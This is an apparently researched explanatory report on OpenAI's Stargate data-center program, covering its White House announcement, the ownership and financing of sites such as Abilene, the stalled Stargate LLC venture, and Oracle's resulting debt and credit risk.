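# The Stargate joint venture: presidential backing for private AI data centers, and how it differs from government pooling of compute

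## Background: what Stargate is and the terms needed to follow it

Stargate is a program of very large data centers for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. President Donald Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside the heads of OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States. Its initial equity funders, who put in money in return for ownership, were OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. OpenAI also tied the project to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

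In some published scenarios of how AGI might arrive, a government plays the decisive role by merging the leading AI companies or moving their computing power into a single national project. Whether a president's backing of one private build-out is an early form of that state-run project depends largely on who owns the machines, who decides what they run, and which legal powers the government has used.

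### Why AI labs need such large data centers

Compute means the chips and running time available for training and operating AI models. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use compute for training and inference. Training is the long calculation that produces a model. Many thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data, constantly exchanging results. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question.

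Labs keep enlarging their training runs because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more compute and data. Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, expresses "a very strong conviction about scaling laws" in *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a long feature in the data center trade publication DCD, and says the company is constantly short of capacity. The compute needed for inference grows with the number of users. According to leaked documents that DCD cites, OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on inference with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in the first half of 2025, compared with $3.77 billion in all of 2024.

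OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the two needs as a loop in which more compute yields better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI is defending its own spending here, and its argument holds only as long as the revenue keeps up.

Keeping the chips in one place speeds up training, because they constantly exchange results and longer cables slow that exchange. Keith Heyde, OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, told DCD that the best size for a training site was between one and two gigawatts, and that above two the network distances became too long. He also said that this constraint had relaxed somewhat over the preceding year, since several campuses can now train one model together if enough bandwidth connects them. Google had already trained its Gemini 1 Ultra model across more than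 one data center cluster. A project to combine the compute of several owners might therefore leave much of the hardware where it is.

### The layers of a data center

Several companies usually share a site of this kind, each responsible for one layer of it. DCD traced these layers at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. The first layer is land and power. Lancium, a developer that began in cryptocurrency mining, owns the campus, which gets electricity from the grid and from gas generators on the site. Lancium leases the land to Crusoe, another company with a past in cryptocurrency. Crusoe handles the next layer, the buildings, with the contractor DPR and several subcontractors under it.

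The chips come from Nvidia. Oracle owns them, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory that the research group Epoch AI maintains from satellite images, permits and company statements. Oracle has agreed to lease the site for 15 years and is also the cloud operator, which means it runs the machines and rents out time on them. OpenAI uses the chips and decides what they work on. In April 2026 it reported that it had trained GPT-5.5, then its newest model, at Abilene.

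So what the press calls OpenAI's data center belongs largely to other companies. The arrangement also varies by site. In Milam County, Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary is building and operating the campus, and SoftBank is to own the hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the American sites. A government that wanted to help or command such a project would have to deal with a different company at each layer, such as the developer over a permit for a gas plant and the lab over which model to train.

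### Gigawatts, IT power and H100-equivalents

Builders describe data centers by their electricity supply, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). In April 2026, Epoch AI put the planned capacity of the seven American Stargate sites at a little over 9 GW and compared it with New York City's peak demand, which the grid operator forecasts at about 11 GW.

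IT power is the part of a site's electricity that goes to the computing equipment, excluding cooling, lighting and other overhead. The developer Vantage lists its Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility will draw about 2 GW, because Texas summers are hot and the site's closed-loop cooling, which saves water, uses more energy than evaporative cooling. Companies do not always say whether they mean IT power or total power. For instance, one Epoch AI count lists the eight buildings at Abilene at 1.2 GW, while another lists the same buildings at 824 MW.

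Power is only a rough guide to computing ability, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI therefore converts chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The conversion uses each chip's highest rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI work. One building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power and holds about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Epoch AI counts these as 127,000 H100-equivalents, so each chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The unit compares rated speeds, but the work a lab actually gets out of a site also depends on how busy the network and software keep the chips.

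### The Microsoft plan that came first

The name Stargate is older than the White House event. At the end of March 2024, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed a story from the technology news site The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data center project that could cost $100 billion. The project included a supercomputer called "Stargate" that would start up in 2028. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest backer and, until January 2025, its exclusive provider of new cloud capacity. Kahn (2024) noted a few days later, in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, that Microsoft would carry the cost.

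The following January, The Information reported more details, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes at length in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*. Planning began in 2023, after the sudden success of ChatGPT. Microsoft employees called the machine Mercury, while OpenAI called it Stargate, after a 1994 film about a device for instant travel between solar systems. It would have contained millions of chips, and the target date in this account was around 2030 instead of 2028. DCD gives its size as 5 GW on a single site, about as much as all the data centers in Virginia, the world's largest market, had in 2025.

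The talks failed during 2024. DCD reports that Microsoft had grown cautious about spending so much on a company that was becoming a rival, and that OpenAI thought Microsoft too slow. The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster* adds an earlier cause, based on New York Times interviews with 19 people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Microsoft for billions more in the fall of 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seemed open to the request but had second thoughts after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman that November. These explanations are compatible, but they come mostly from insiders speaking to reporters, and Microsoft gave no account of the failed talks when it announced new terms with OpenAI in January 2025.

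OpenAI looked for capacity elsewhere. In June 2024 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sign a $10 billion computing deal with Oracle. Oracle and Crusoe had been discussing the Abilene site with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but Musk chose to build in Memphis, and OpenAI took xAI's place. Because of Microsoft's exclusive position, Oracle was to lease the first 200 MW to Microsoft, which would then provide the capacity to OpenAI. Crusoe began construction that June, five months before the presidential election.

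On the day of the White House event, Microsoft (2025) announced that its exclusivity on new capacity had become a right of first refusal, meaning OpenAI must offer Microsoft the chance to supply new capacity first and may use another provider if Microsoft declines. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity of its own, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept its rights to use OpenAI's technology and its share of revenue, and its cloud remained the only one through which outside developers could reach OpenAI's models. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, and DCD understands that the arrangement at Abilene then no longer went through Microsoft.

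In October 2025 Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Under a later amendment, Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI may offer its products on any provider's cloud.

Politics played a part in reviving the plan. According to DCD, Trump's election gave OpenAI an opening, because the new president promised to cut red tape and because Musk, a rival, was then close to him. But a term in a private agreement had kept OpenAI from contracting freely with Oracle, and the parties to that agreement changed that term themselves.

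### Three things called Stargate

In January 2025, "Stargate" referred to a company, Stargate LLC, incorporated in Delaware. SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, was to be chairman. Gardizy (2026) reported in The Information that the venture had no staff by February 2026.

By then the name covered much more than the company. In July 2025 OpenAI was already calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). The name covered partnerships with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, as well as investments by foreign partners. OpenAI executives told Seetharaman and Wang of Reuters that it included almost all of OpenAI's work on chips and data centers, even projects that began months before the announcement.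 In the spring of 2026 OpenAI described Stargate as an "umbrella for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times.

Individual sites also carry the Stargate name. OpenAI calls the Abilene site "Stargate I", and other projects are named Stargate UAE and Stargate Norway. Stargate LLC does not necessarily own any part of a site with Stargate in its name.

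Because "Stargate" can mean either the company or the wider program, claims about its progress are hard to interpret. In January 2025, the $500 billion figure was the amount a new company intended to invest. That September, OpenAI (2025) reported being ahead of schedule toward the same figure, but it was counting planned investment across the whole program, including CoreWeave's projects. A statement that "Stargate" has raised money, built a site or run into trouble may therefore be true of only the program or only the company.

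### Endorsement, facilitation and direction

Governments can take part in a build-out like this to different degrees. Endorsement means that the president publicly supports a project and promises to clear obstacles, but the government doesn't fund or direct it. A company with only an endorsement still has to find its own land, lenders and chips, and it can change its plans without the government's permission. Trump's appearance with the three executives was an endorsement.

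With facilitation, the government supplies something the project needs, such as land, permits, licences or capital steered by a trade deal, while a company owns and uses the compute. Leasing federal land for a data center campus would be one example. The government gains some leverage because it can refuse the lease or attach conditions, but the lab still chooses which models to train.

Direction means that the government decides who may use the compute and for what. The government would be directing compute if it ordered Oracle to turn over the chips at Abilene to a defense agency or to one of OpenAI's competitors. The line between direction and facilitation can blur when government help comes with conditions. If a federal lease reserved a tenth of a site's running time for government work, officials would be directing that tenth, even though the company accepted the terms voluntarily.

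Pooling compute means bringing chips held by several labs or companies under one project, by merger, forced sale or order. A government could direct the use of a single site without pooling compute. Compute can also move from one lab's plans to another's with no official involved, as happened at Abilene when xAI went to Memphis and OpenAI took over xAI's place in the queue.

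## The White House announcement and the company it announced

Trump announced Stargate in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, stood with him and spoke. Nobody from MGX spoke, but Son named the fund as an investing partner. He also named Nvidia as a technology partner and Microsoft as a supporter.

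### What the companies and the president promised

Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that a new American company would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". Son said the partners would immediately begin deploying $100 billion and aimed to reach $500 billion within four years, noting that this was within Trump's term. In their joint statement that day, OpenAI and SoftBank gave the same two sums but wrote only that the company "intends to invest" the $500 billion.

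Estimates of how many jobs Stargate would create varied. Altman and the joint statement both gave a figure of hundreds of thousands, with no date, and nobody explained the basis for it. In July 2025 OpenAI estimated that a further 4.5 GW of data centers would create more than 100,000 jobs. That count included permanent jobs at the sites, short-term construction work, and indirect jobs in manufacturing and local services.

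It is also unclear how much of the $500 billion was new. In December 2024 Son had promised Trump that SoftBank would invest $100 billion in the United States, and Trump had urged him to make it $200 billion. At the announcement, Son recounted this exchange and said he had now come back with $500 billion, as if Stargate were an enlarged version of the same pledge. A few minutes later Trump said Stargate was in addition to the earlier pledge. Son had made a similar promise ahead of Trump's first term, when, according to PBS News, he committed to $50 billion of new investments, including a large stake in the troubled office-sharing company WeWork.

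Trump said he would help "a lot through emergency declarations", mainly so that the companies could get enough electricity, and that they could build power plants beside their data centers if they wanted. He had declared a national energy emergency the day before. At the end of the announcement, a reporter asked whether he would rescind an order by his predecessor, Joe Biden, that opened federal land to data centers. According to the unofficial transcript in The Singju Post, Trump said he would not, and that he would like to see such land opened up.

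Neither the speakers nor the joint statement mentioned a federal grant, loan, purchase contract or order. When a reporter asked about the financing two days later, Trump answered, "The government's not putting up anything," according to Mediaite's *‘Does It Bother You?’ Trump Asked Twice About Elon Musk*. Callanan, in *Will Musk shoot down “Stargate?”*, also found no federal funding in the plan, but considered federal support essential because the companies needed power and permission to build on federal land.

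Goldman (2025) noted in Fortune that September that Stargate's promoters had touted it as a public–private partnership with the Trump administration. The label fits loosely at best, because the public body in such a partnership normally signs a contract and contributes money or assets, or takes on part of the risk. On January 21, the administration offered help with power and permits but signed nothing with the companies.

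Trump promised to make things as easy as possible for Stargate and asked for no share of it in return, though he could have. Later in the same press conference, he suggested that whoever bought the video app TikTok should give half of it to the United States in exchange for the permit it needed to operate. Ellison said that sounded like a good deal.

Trump did not ask for compute either. In their joint statement, OpenAI and SoftBank described the planned data centers as infrastructure "for OpenAI". They reserved no capacity for the government and gave no agency a say in how the data centers would be used, although they also called them a "strategic capability" for the national security of America and its allies.

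### A deal older than the administration

All three executives told Trump that the project depended on him. Ellison said it would be "simply impossible" without him, and Son said the partners would not have decided to go ahead if Trump had lost the election. Yet Ellison also said that the first data centers, ten buildings of half a million square feet each, were already under construction in Texas. Crusoe had started work there in June 2024, when Biden was still running for re-election.

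Kang and Metz reported in the New York Times article *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that Stargate had been in development for months and that the partners timed the announcement so Trump could take credit for it in his first days in office. The Washington Post reported on January 24, 2025 that the companies had worked on the deal months before Trump won the election. According to Fortune (2025), it was unclear what part Trump and his team had played in putting the deal together.

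Son's claim may still be true of the new company. He said the partners had signed their agreement only the day before, on Inauguration Day, and SoftBank might have held back under a different president. The only evidence for this is Son's own word, given while he thanked Trump in front of reporters. The signing also did not settle everything, since the partners said in their joint statement that they were evaluating further sites "as we finalize definitive agreements". Ten days later OpenAI was publicly asking for proposals on land and power.

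OpenAI had been courting Trump since the spring of 2024. Hagey, Mattioli and Dawsey of the Wall Street Journal described the effort in a July 2025 article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. In June 2024, OpenAI executives met Trump in a Las Vegas hotel, showed him their unreleased video generator Sora, and argued for government investment in AI infrastructure and for setting aside local regulations and environmental reviews. A few days later, Trump told a podcast host that environmental rules were holding America back against China. By July 2024, the need for AI infrastructure was part of his platform.

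The election made things harder for Altman because Elon Musk had become Trump's biggest donor. Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, was now suing it, and ran the competing lab xAI. Altman could not get into the meetings that other technology executives attended at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. OpenAI hired the lobbyist Jeff Miller and Chris LaCivita, an adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. Ellison, who had known Trump for years, vouched for Altman, and Altman gave $1 million to the inauguration.

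Days before the ceremony, Altman spoke to Trump by phone for 25 minutes. Kang and Metz, citing three people familiar with the call, report that Altman said the industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration. He also said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had completed a $100 billion deal to build the data centers needed to get there before China.

Much of the value of the president's presence to OpenAI was political. The Information reported that at the end of 2024 Altman was getting too little server capacity from Microsoft and faced a lawsuit from a man close to the incoming president. Standing beside Trump immediately helped with the problem of the lawsuit. It also put OpenAI at the center of the new administration's plans for AI, with a public promise of help on power supply.

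According to a New York Times passage that Siegler quotes, OpenAI executives were "struggling to secure the $100 billion they needed" while they worked on their political connections. That is hard to reconcile with the completed deal Altman had described to Trump.

### Musk's charge and Altman's reply

Musk learned the details of Stargate from television and attacked it within hours on X, his social media platform. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote. He added that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and said he had this on good authority (Gold, 2025, *Musk bashes NZ$880b AI project Trump announced*).

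Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know," according to GZERO Media. He invited Musk to visit the first site, which was already under way. He added that what was great for the country was not always best for Musk's companies, and said he hoped Musk would mostly put America first in his new role.

Musk had obvious reasons to disparage the project, and his claim was wrong if he meant SoftBank's cash. The Hill found that SoftBank had about $24.3 billion in cash on its balance sheet at the end of September 2024. That was only a quarter of the first $100 billion, and SoftBank could hardly spend all of it on one project. A source familiar with Stargate told The Hill that the $100 billion would combine equity from the founding partners with money from co-investors, debt and other sources.

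According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, the partners had not disclosed how much each would contribute, and they did not need the whole sum on hand because they could borrow or bring in other investors. Companies usually finance large construction projects this way, so on January 21 much of the $100 billion was money the partners expected to raise.

Altman's invitation to Abilene did not answer the charge that Stargate LLC lacked funds. Crusoe and Oracle had begun the data center project there before the company existed, so the site showed only that somebody was paying for it.

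When a reporter asked whether the partners had the money, Trump said, "I don't know if they do," adding that they were very rich people, so he hoped they did. His staff were reportedly furious with Musk for undermining the announcement, according to Nolan (2025), in *Trump staffers are reportedly ‘furious’ with Elon Musk*. Trump attributed the quarrel to personal dislike, saying of Musk, "He hates one of the people in the deal." Trump did not withdraw his endorsement over the dispute, and nobody in the administration is known to have asked the companies for proof of funds.

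### Who was to own and run the venture

Son was chairman, SoftBank handled finance, OpenAI handled operations, and Oracle was to provide hardware and software infrastructure, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The partners did not publish their stakes. Mascarenhas and Efrati reported in The Information on January 23 that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion and would each own 40 percent. Oracle and MGX would contribute about $7 billion each. The four contributions total about $52 billion, roughly half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full $500 billion. Lenders and limited partners (investors who take no part in management) would supply the rest.

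Later reporting suggests that not all of these commitments were firm. In July 2025 The Decoder, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, put the SoftBank and OpenAI commitments at $18 billion each and said that Oracle and MGX had made no concrete investment promises.

According to the reported figures, neither lead partner held a majority. SoftBank was responsible for raising the money and OpenAI for deciding how to use it, but some decisions, such as where to build a campus, affect both cost and operations. If the two disagreed, neither could outvote the other unless their private agreement included a way to break ties.

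Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told GZERO Media that OpenAI could use its operational role to give itself an advantage even if other AI developers gained access to the data centers. The Financial Times reported the same week that Stargate would serve OpenAI exclusively. The venture combined several companies' money to supply one lab with compute, while OpenAI's competitors kept their own compute.

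Of the prospective owners, MGX had the closest ties to a state, the United Arab Emirates. The Journal's account in To Vima describes it as the fund of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. MGX had invested in both OpenAI and xAI, so it had money on each side of the quarrel between Altman and Musk. The announced structure gave MGX an interest in the company but gave none to the US government, which hosted the announcement.

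### What became of Stargate LLC

In June 2025 Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that Stargate was "not formed yet", according to Siegler's *'Stargate' Gazing*. A company called Stargate LLC was registered in Delaware, but registration there takes little more than a filing. Catz presumably meant that the partners had not yet given it the capital and contracts to operate. Her remark is especially useful evidence because she was speaking on the record for one of the venture's founders, while most other evidence about it comes from unnamed insiders.

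A month later, Brown and Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off* that the venture had not completed a single data center deal. SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about basic terms, including where to build and how much to build on sites tied to SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs. The near-term plan had shrunk to building one small data center in Ohio by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Altman was using the Stargate name, a SoftBank trademark, for projects outside the partnership.

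OpenAI announced the 4.5 GW deal with Oracle the day after the Journal's story appeared. The company said it expected to exceed the original commitment and wrote of "strong momentum" with SoftBank. It cited site assessments and data center design work as evidence, which is consistent with the Journal's finding that OpenAI and SoftBank had no site under contract. OpenAI also told Bloomberg that SoftBank was not financing any of the new Oracle capacity. On August 7, Bloomberg reported that the project had still not started and had raised none of its $500 billion budget. It attributed the delay to market uncertainty, American trade policy and the valuation of AI hardware.

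Gardizy's February 2026 report in The Information, based on accounts from three people involved, gives the most detailed account of the failure. As The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes it, the venture had no staff and was developing no data centers more than a year after the announcement, and the people involved called it a "shelved idea". Particle.news' *Stargate AI Buildout Stumbles as Partner Disputes Drag On* adds that it had no dedicated leader and had not broken ground. By then, builders were working on several sites with the Stargate name, but those sites had other owners.

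The partners had disagreed over who would own and control the data centers. Tom's Hardware describes a three-way dispute in which OpenAI wanted to own them itself so that its future would not depend on outside cloud providers. Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives* also lists disagreements over leadership and financial responsibility, both of which the January statement had appeared to settle.

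Several outlets repeated the February story, but they all relied on Gardizy's reporting, so the repetition adds little to its reliability. The story is more credible because it is consistent with Catz's remark and with the Journal's findings from the previous summer. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. In a column in The Information that week (2026), Gardizy described a running joke in the data center industry, told even inside OpenAI, that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe".

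No partner broke any known obligation to the government when the company stalled. Trump had announced $500 billion and Son a four-year goal, but no published agreement gave a federal agency the right to demand either or gave officials a role in settling the partners' disputes.

### Separate contracts with Oracle and SoftBank

OpenAI needed the compute and could not wait for the venture. It first tried to build its own data centers, but lenders doubted that a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model could repay them. It then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate agreement with each.

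OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 GW of capacity at several American sites. OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $300 billion that September. Oracle borrows the money and leases the capacity to OpenAI, according to Sherwood News, and the two companies share any cost overruns and savings. SoftBank is not part of this agreement and has no say over its sites.

The agreement with SoftBank covers the campus in Milam County, Texas, where construction of a 1 GW site began in October 2025. The Decoder describes it as a compromise. SoftBank gets to develop and own the project through its energy subsidiary, an arrangement that had been a point of contention the previous summer. OpenAI signs a long-term lease and controls the design, which affects how well the site runs its models.

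These contracts avoid the problem that had blocked the joint venture. Partners who own a company together have to agree on each site, its financing and its operator before anyone can build. With a lease, one company owns the site and another pays to use it, so a dispute in Milam County need not delay construction in Oracle's half of the program. In exchange, OpenAI gave up ownership of the data centers. Financial News (2026) reports that the partner owns them under both agreements, while OpenAI retains control over their design.

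Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. That may be a sound reason to lease, but according to The Information, OpenAI decided to lease only after lenders had turned the company down.

OpenAI wanted Oracle and SoftBank to commit to 10 GW by the end of 2025, with the capacity to follow over three years. In September it said it was on a clear path to that total, but according to Particle.news it ended the year with about 7.5 GW. These figures are for contracted capacity, most of which did not yet exist. OpenAI also made deals with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras to cover its needs, so Oracle and SoftBank, two of the original partners, became separate suppliers among several. MGX, another original partner,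 was already missing from OpenAI's July 2025 update, as Siegler noticed.

### The departures of 2026

In April 2026 The Information reported that three senior executives who had helped launch the original Stargate initiative had left OpenAI or were about to leave. They were Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in the early effort; Shamez Hemani, who worked on business development and compute planning; and Anuj Saharan, who also held a senior compute role. All three were joining Meta, a direct competitor for data center capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026).

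Baxtel's *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* describes Hoeschele as the leader of the joint venture. He could have led it even if Stargate LLC had no staff, as reported, because he and his colleagues worked for OpenAI.

In March, the month before they left, OpenAI had split its compute operations into three teams, for data center design, commercial partnerships and managing existing facilities. Keith Heyde, the infrastructure chief, also left in 2026, and Chris Malone, the head of data centers, followed in August. TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* (2026) presents Malone's exit as a further sign that OpenAI is moving away from building data centers itself. The departures alone are weak evidence for that, because at least thirteen other senior people left OpenAI the same year, many of them from unrelated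 jobs. OpenAI responded that it had reorganized to support the scale and pace of its work and still had a strong data center team. Sachin Katti, who came from Intel, continued to oversee Stargate.

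## How the data centers are paid for and who bears the losses

OpenAI rents its data centers, so other companies have to raise the money to build them, and they spend most of it before OpenAI has earned the revenue to cover its bills. At Abilene, the money passes through a construction loan, a building lease and a contract for computing time, and each party depends on the next one to pay.

### The chain at Abilene

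A joint venture of Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the buildings at Abilene, which stand on about 900 acres that Lancium leases out, according to Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Primary is a young advisory firm that brought the other partners together but put in little money. The partners announced the venture, with $3.4 billion for the first two buildings, three months before the White House event (Crusoe, 2024).

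A venture of this kind is a project company, which owns a single development and borrows against it, so its lenders usually have a claim on that site but not on the owners' other assets. JPMorgan lent the Abilene venture $2.3 billion for the first phase in January 2025. That May, a group of lenders led by JPMorgan added $7.1 billion for six more buildings, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). Crusoe (2025) put the whole project at $15 billion, so loans cover a little over 60 percent. The trade magazine DBTA, citing the Financial Times, gives a slightly higher loan total of $9.6 billion and puts the owners' cash at around $5 billion.

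Crusoe had never built anything close to this size, but the banks could lend to it because it already had a tenant. When the law firm Kirkland & Ellis announced the first loan in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a Fortune 100 company had already signed a long lease for the entire project. That tenant is Oracle, whose rent repays the loans, so the banks rely mainly on Oracle's credit and only indirectly on OpenAI's. Kirkland & Ellis called Stargate a "federal government initiative", but all the financing it described was private. The Decoder noted that Stargate LLC contributed no money.

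Oracle then has to fill the buildings with chips. Reuters' *Oracle to buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips* (2025), also drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Oracle's order for Abilene was for about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At about $40 billion, or roughly $100,000 per chip, the order cost more than two and a half times as much as the buildings. Oracle sells the computing time to OpenAI.

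OpenAI pays Oracle partly from revenue and partly from investors' money. In 2025 it took in $13 billion and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

| Party | What it holds | What it owes | What it can lose if OpenAI needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Land | Power infrastructure for the site | Ground rent, if the owners of the buildings fail |
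| Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary | Buildings | Ground rent and loan payments | Their roughly $5 billion in cash, if Oracle stops paying rent |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | A claim on the project | Nothing further once the loans are paid out | Part of more than $9 billion, after the owners' cash is gone |
| Oracle | Chips | Rent for 15 years, plus its own bonds | The income meant to cover the rent and the chips |
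| OpenAI | The right to use the chips | Payments for computing time | Whatever it pays for time it does not use |

### If OpenAI needs less

If OpenAI needed less computing capacity, its shareholders would lose first, because the company would still owe Oracle for what it had contracted. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would bear the loss. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) points out that Oracle would still have to meet its commitments on facilities and equipment in full. The owners of the buildings and their lenders would be safe as long as Oracle kept paying the rent.

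Oracle could also owe rent on data centers after its contract with OpenAI ends. Its main contract with OpenAI runs for five years (Scott, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*), while the Abilene lease runs for fifteen. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes a warning from the risk factors in Oracle's annual report that the terms of its data center leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle would need another customer for the remaining ten, and would have to offer that customer old chips or pay for new ones.

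The resale value of earlier generations of Nvidia chips is very uncertain. Siegler, in *Microsoft Steals a Stargate*, calls it perhaps the biggest open question in the business. The uncertainty also matters to lenders, because some of them take the chips as collateral.

In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion on land next to the first Abilene campus. According to reports that Siegler cites, the expansion was planned for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and OpenAI expected to want the newer Vera Rubin chips by the time the site opened. Oracle looked for another customer, found none and withdrew as well. Nvidia then encouraged Meta to look at the site, and Microsoft eventually took it. Nobody is known to have lost much, but that was because demand for data centers was strong. OpenAI would be most likely to cut back in a general slump, when Microsoft and Meta might not want more capacity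 either.

### Oracle's debt and its largest customer

Oracle has taken on the largest share of the risk. OpenAI has valued its partnership with Oracle at over $300 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors searched Oracle's filings and found neither that figure nor a breakdown of Oracle's backlog by customer. The closest match was a June 2025 notice about an unnamed contract, which Oracle expected to bring in more than $30 billion a year starting in its 2028 fiscal year.

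Oracle's backlog, the value of everything customers have contracted to buy and Oracle has not yet delivered, stood at $638 billion at the end of May 2026. The rating agency S&P estimates that about half of it comes from OpenAI. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis, puts the share at about 45 percent of a later total of $664 billion. Both estimates work out at around $300 billion. Over five years, that is $60 billion a year, more than four times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

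Oracle has to spend long before this money arrives. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its operations produced $32 billion in cash and its capital spending was almost $56 billion. To fill the gap and build a reserve, it raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity, according to its June results (Oracle, 2026). In the following quarter, it spent another $28.5 billion and sold $20 billion of new shares, according to its September results. Its cash shortfall that quarter was $5.4 billion, but would have been almost $17 billion if customers had not paid $11.4 billion in advance.

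At the end of August 2026, Oracle owed about $125 billion in notes and other borrowings. It had also committed to $288 billion in leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Accounting rules keep those leases off the balance sheet until they start, so the debt figure leaves out most of what Oracle has promised to pay.

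In July 2026 S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, noted that bond investors were already pricing the debt closer to junk, meaning below investment grade. Quirke writes that S&P admitted it had underestimated how much Oracle would have to invest, and that it called OpenAI a key credit risk. According to Dong Jing (董静) of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, S&P reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare data centers for their own work if outside demand fell, whereas Oracle would have trouble filling them. Dong adds that a downgrade of one more notch would force some institutions to sell their Oracle bonds, because they are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt.

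Koharki (2026) argues in Fortune's *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that S&P rated Oracle too highly, and Dubitsky would put the rating six notches lower. Prices for credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, also suggest more risk than S&P's rating does. On October 19, 2026, CNBC reported a price of 295 basis points for Oracle, so insuring $10 million of its debt cost about $295,000 a year. A year earlier the price had been below 60 basis points. Swap prices are a rough measure of the chance of default because they also move with investors' moods and demand for hedging.

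Oracle has answered these doubts partly by having customers pay more of the cost. By June 2026, its large AI contracts included $75 billion of hardware that customers had paid for in advance or supplied themselves. In October, it promised investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion in new debt and equity through May 2030, and forecast about $30 billion in free cash flow for fiscal 2029, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value* (Prior, 2026). Its share price rose 11 percent that day.

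The following month Oracle raised $20 billion, apparently the whole of this allowance. On November 20 it said publicly that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary would be wrong. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, notes that Oracle did not say which reports it meant. The funding includes vendor financing, which is credit from Oracle's suppliers.

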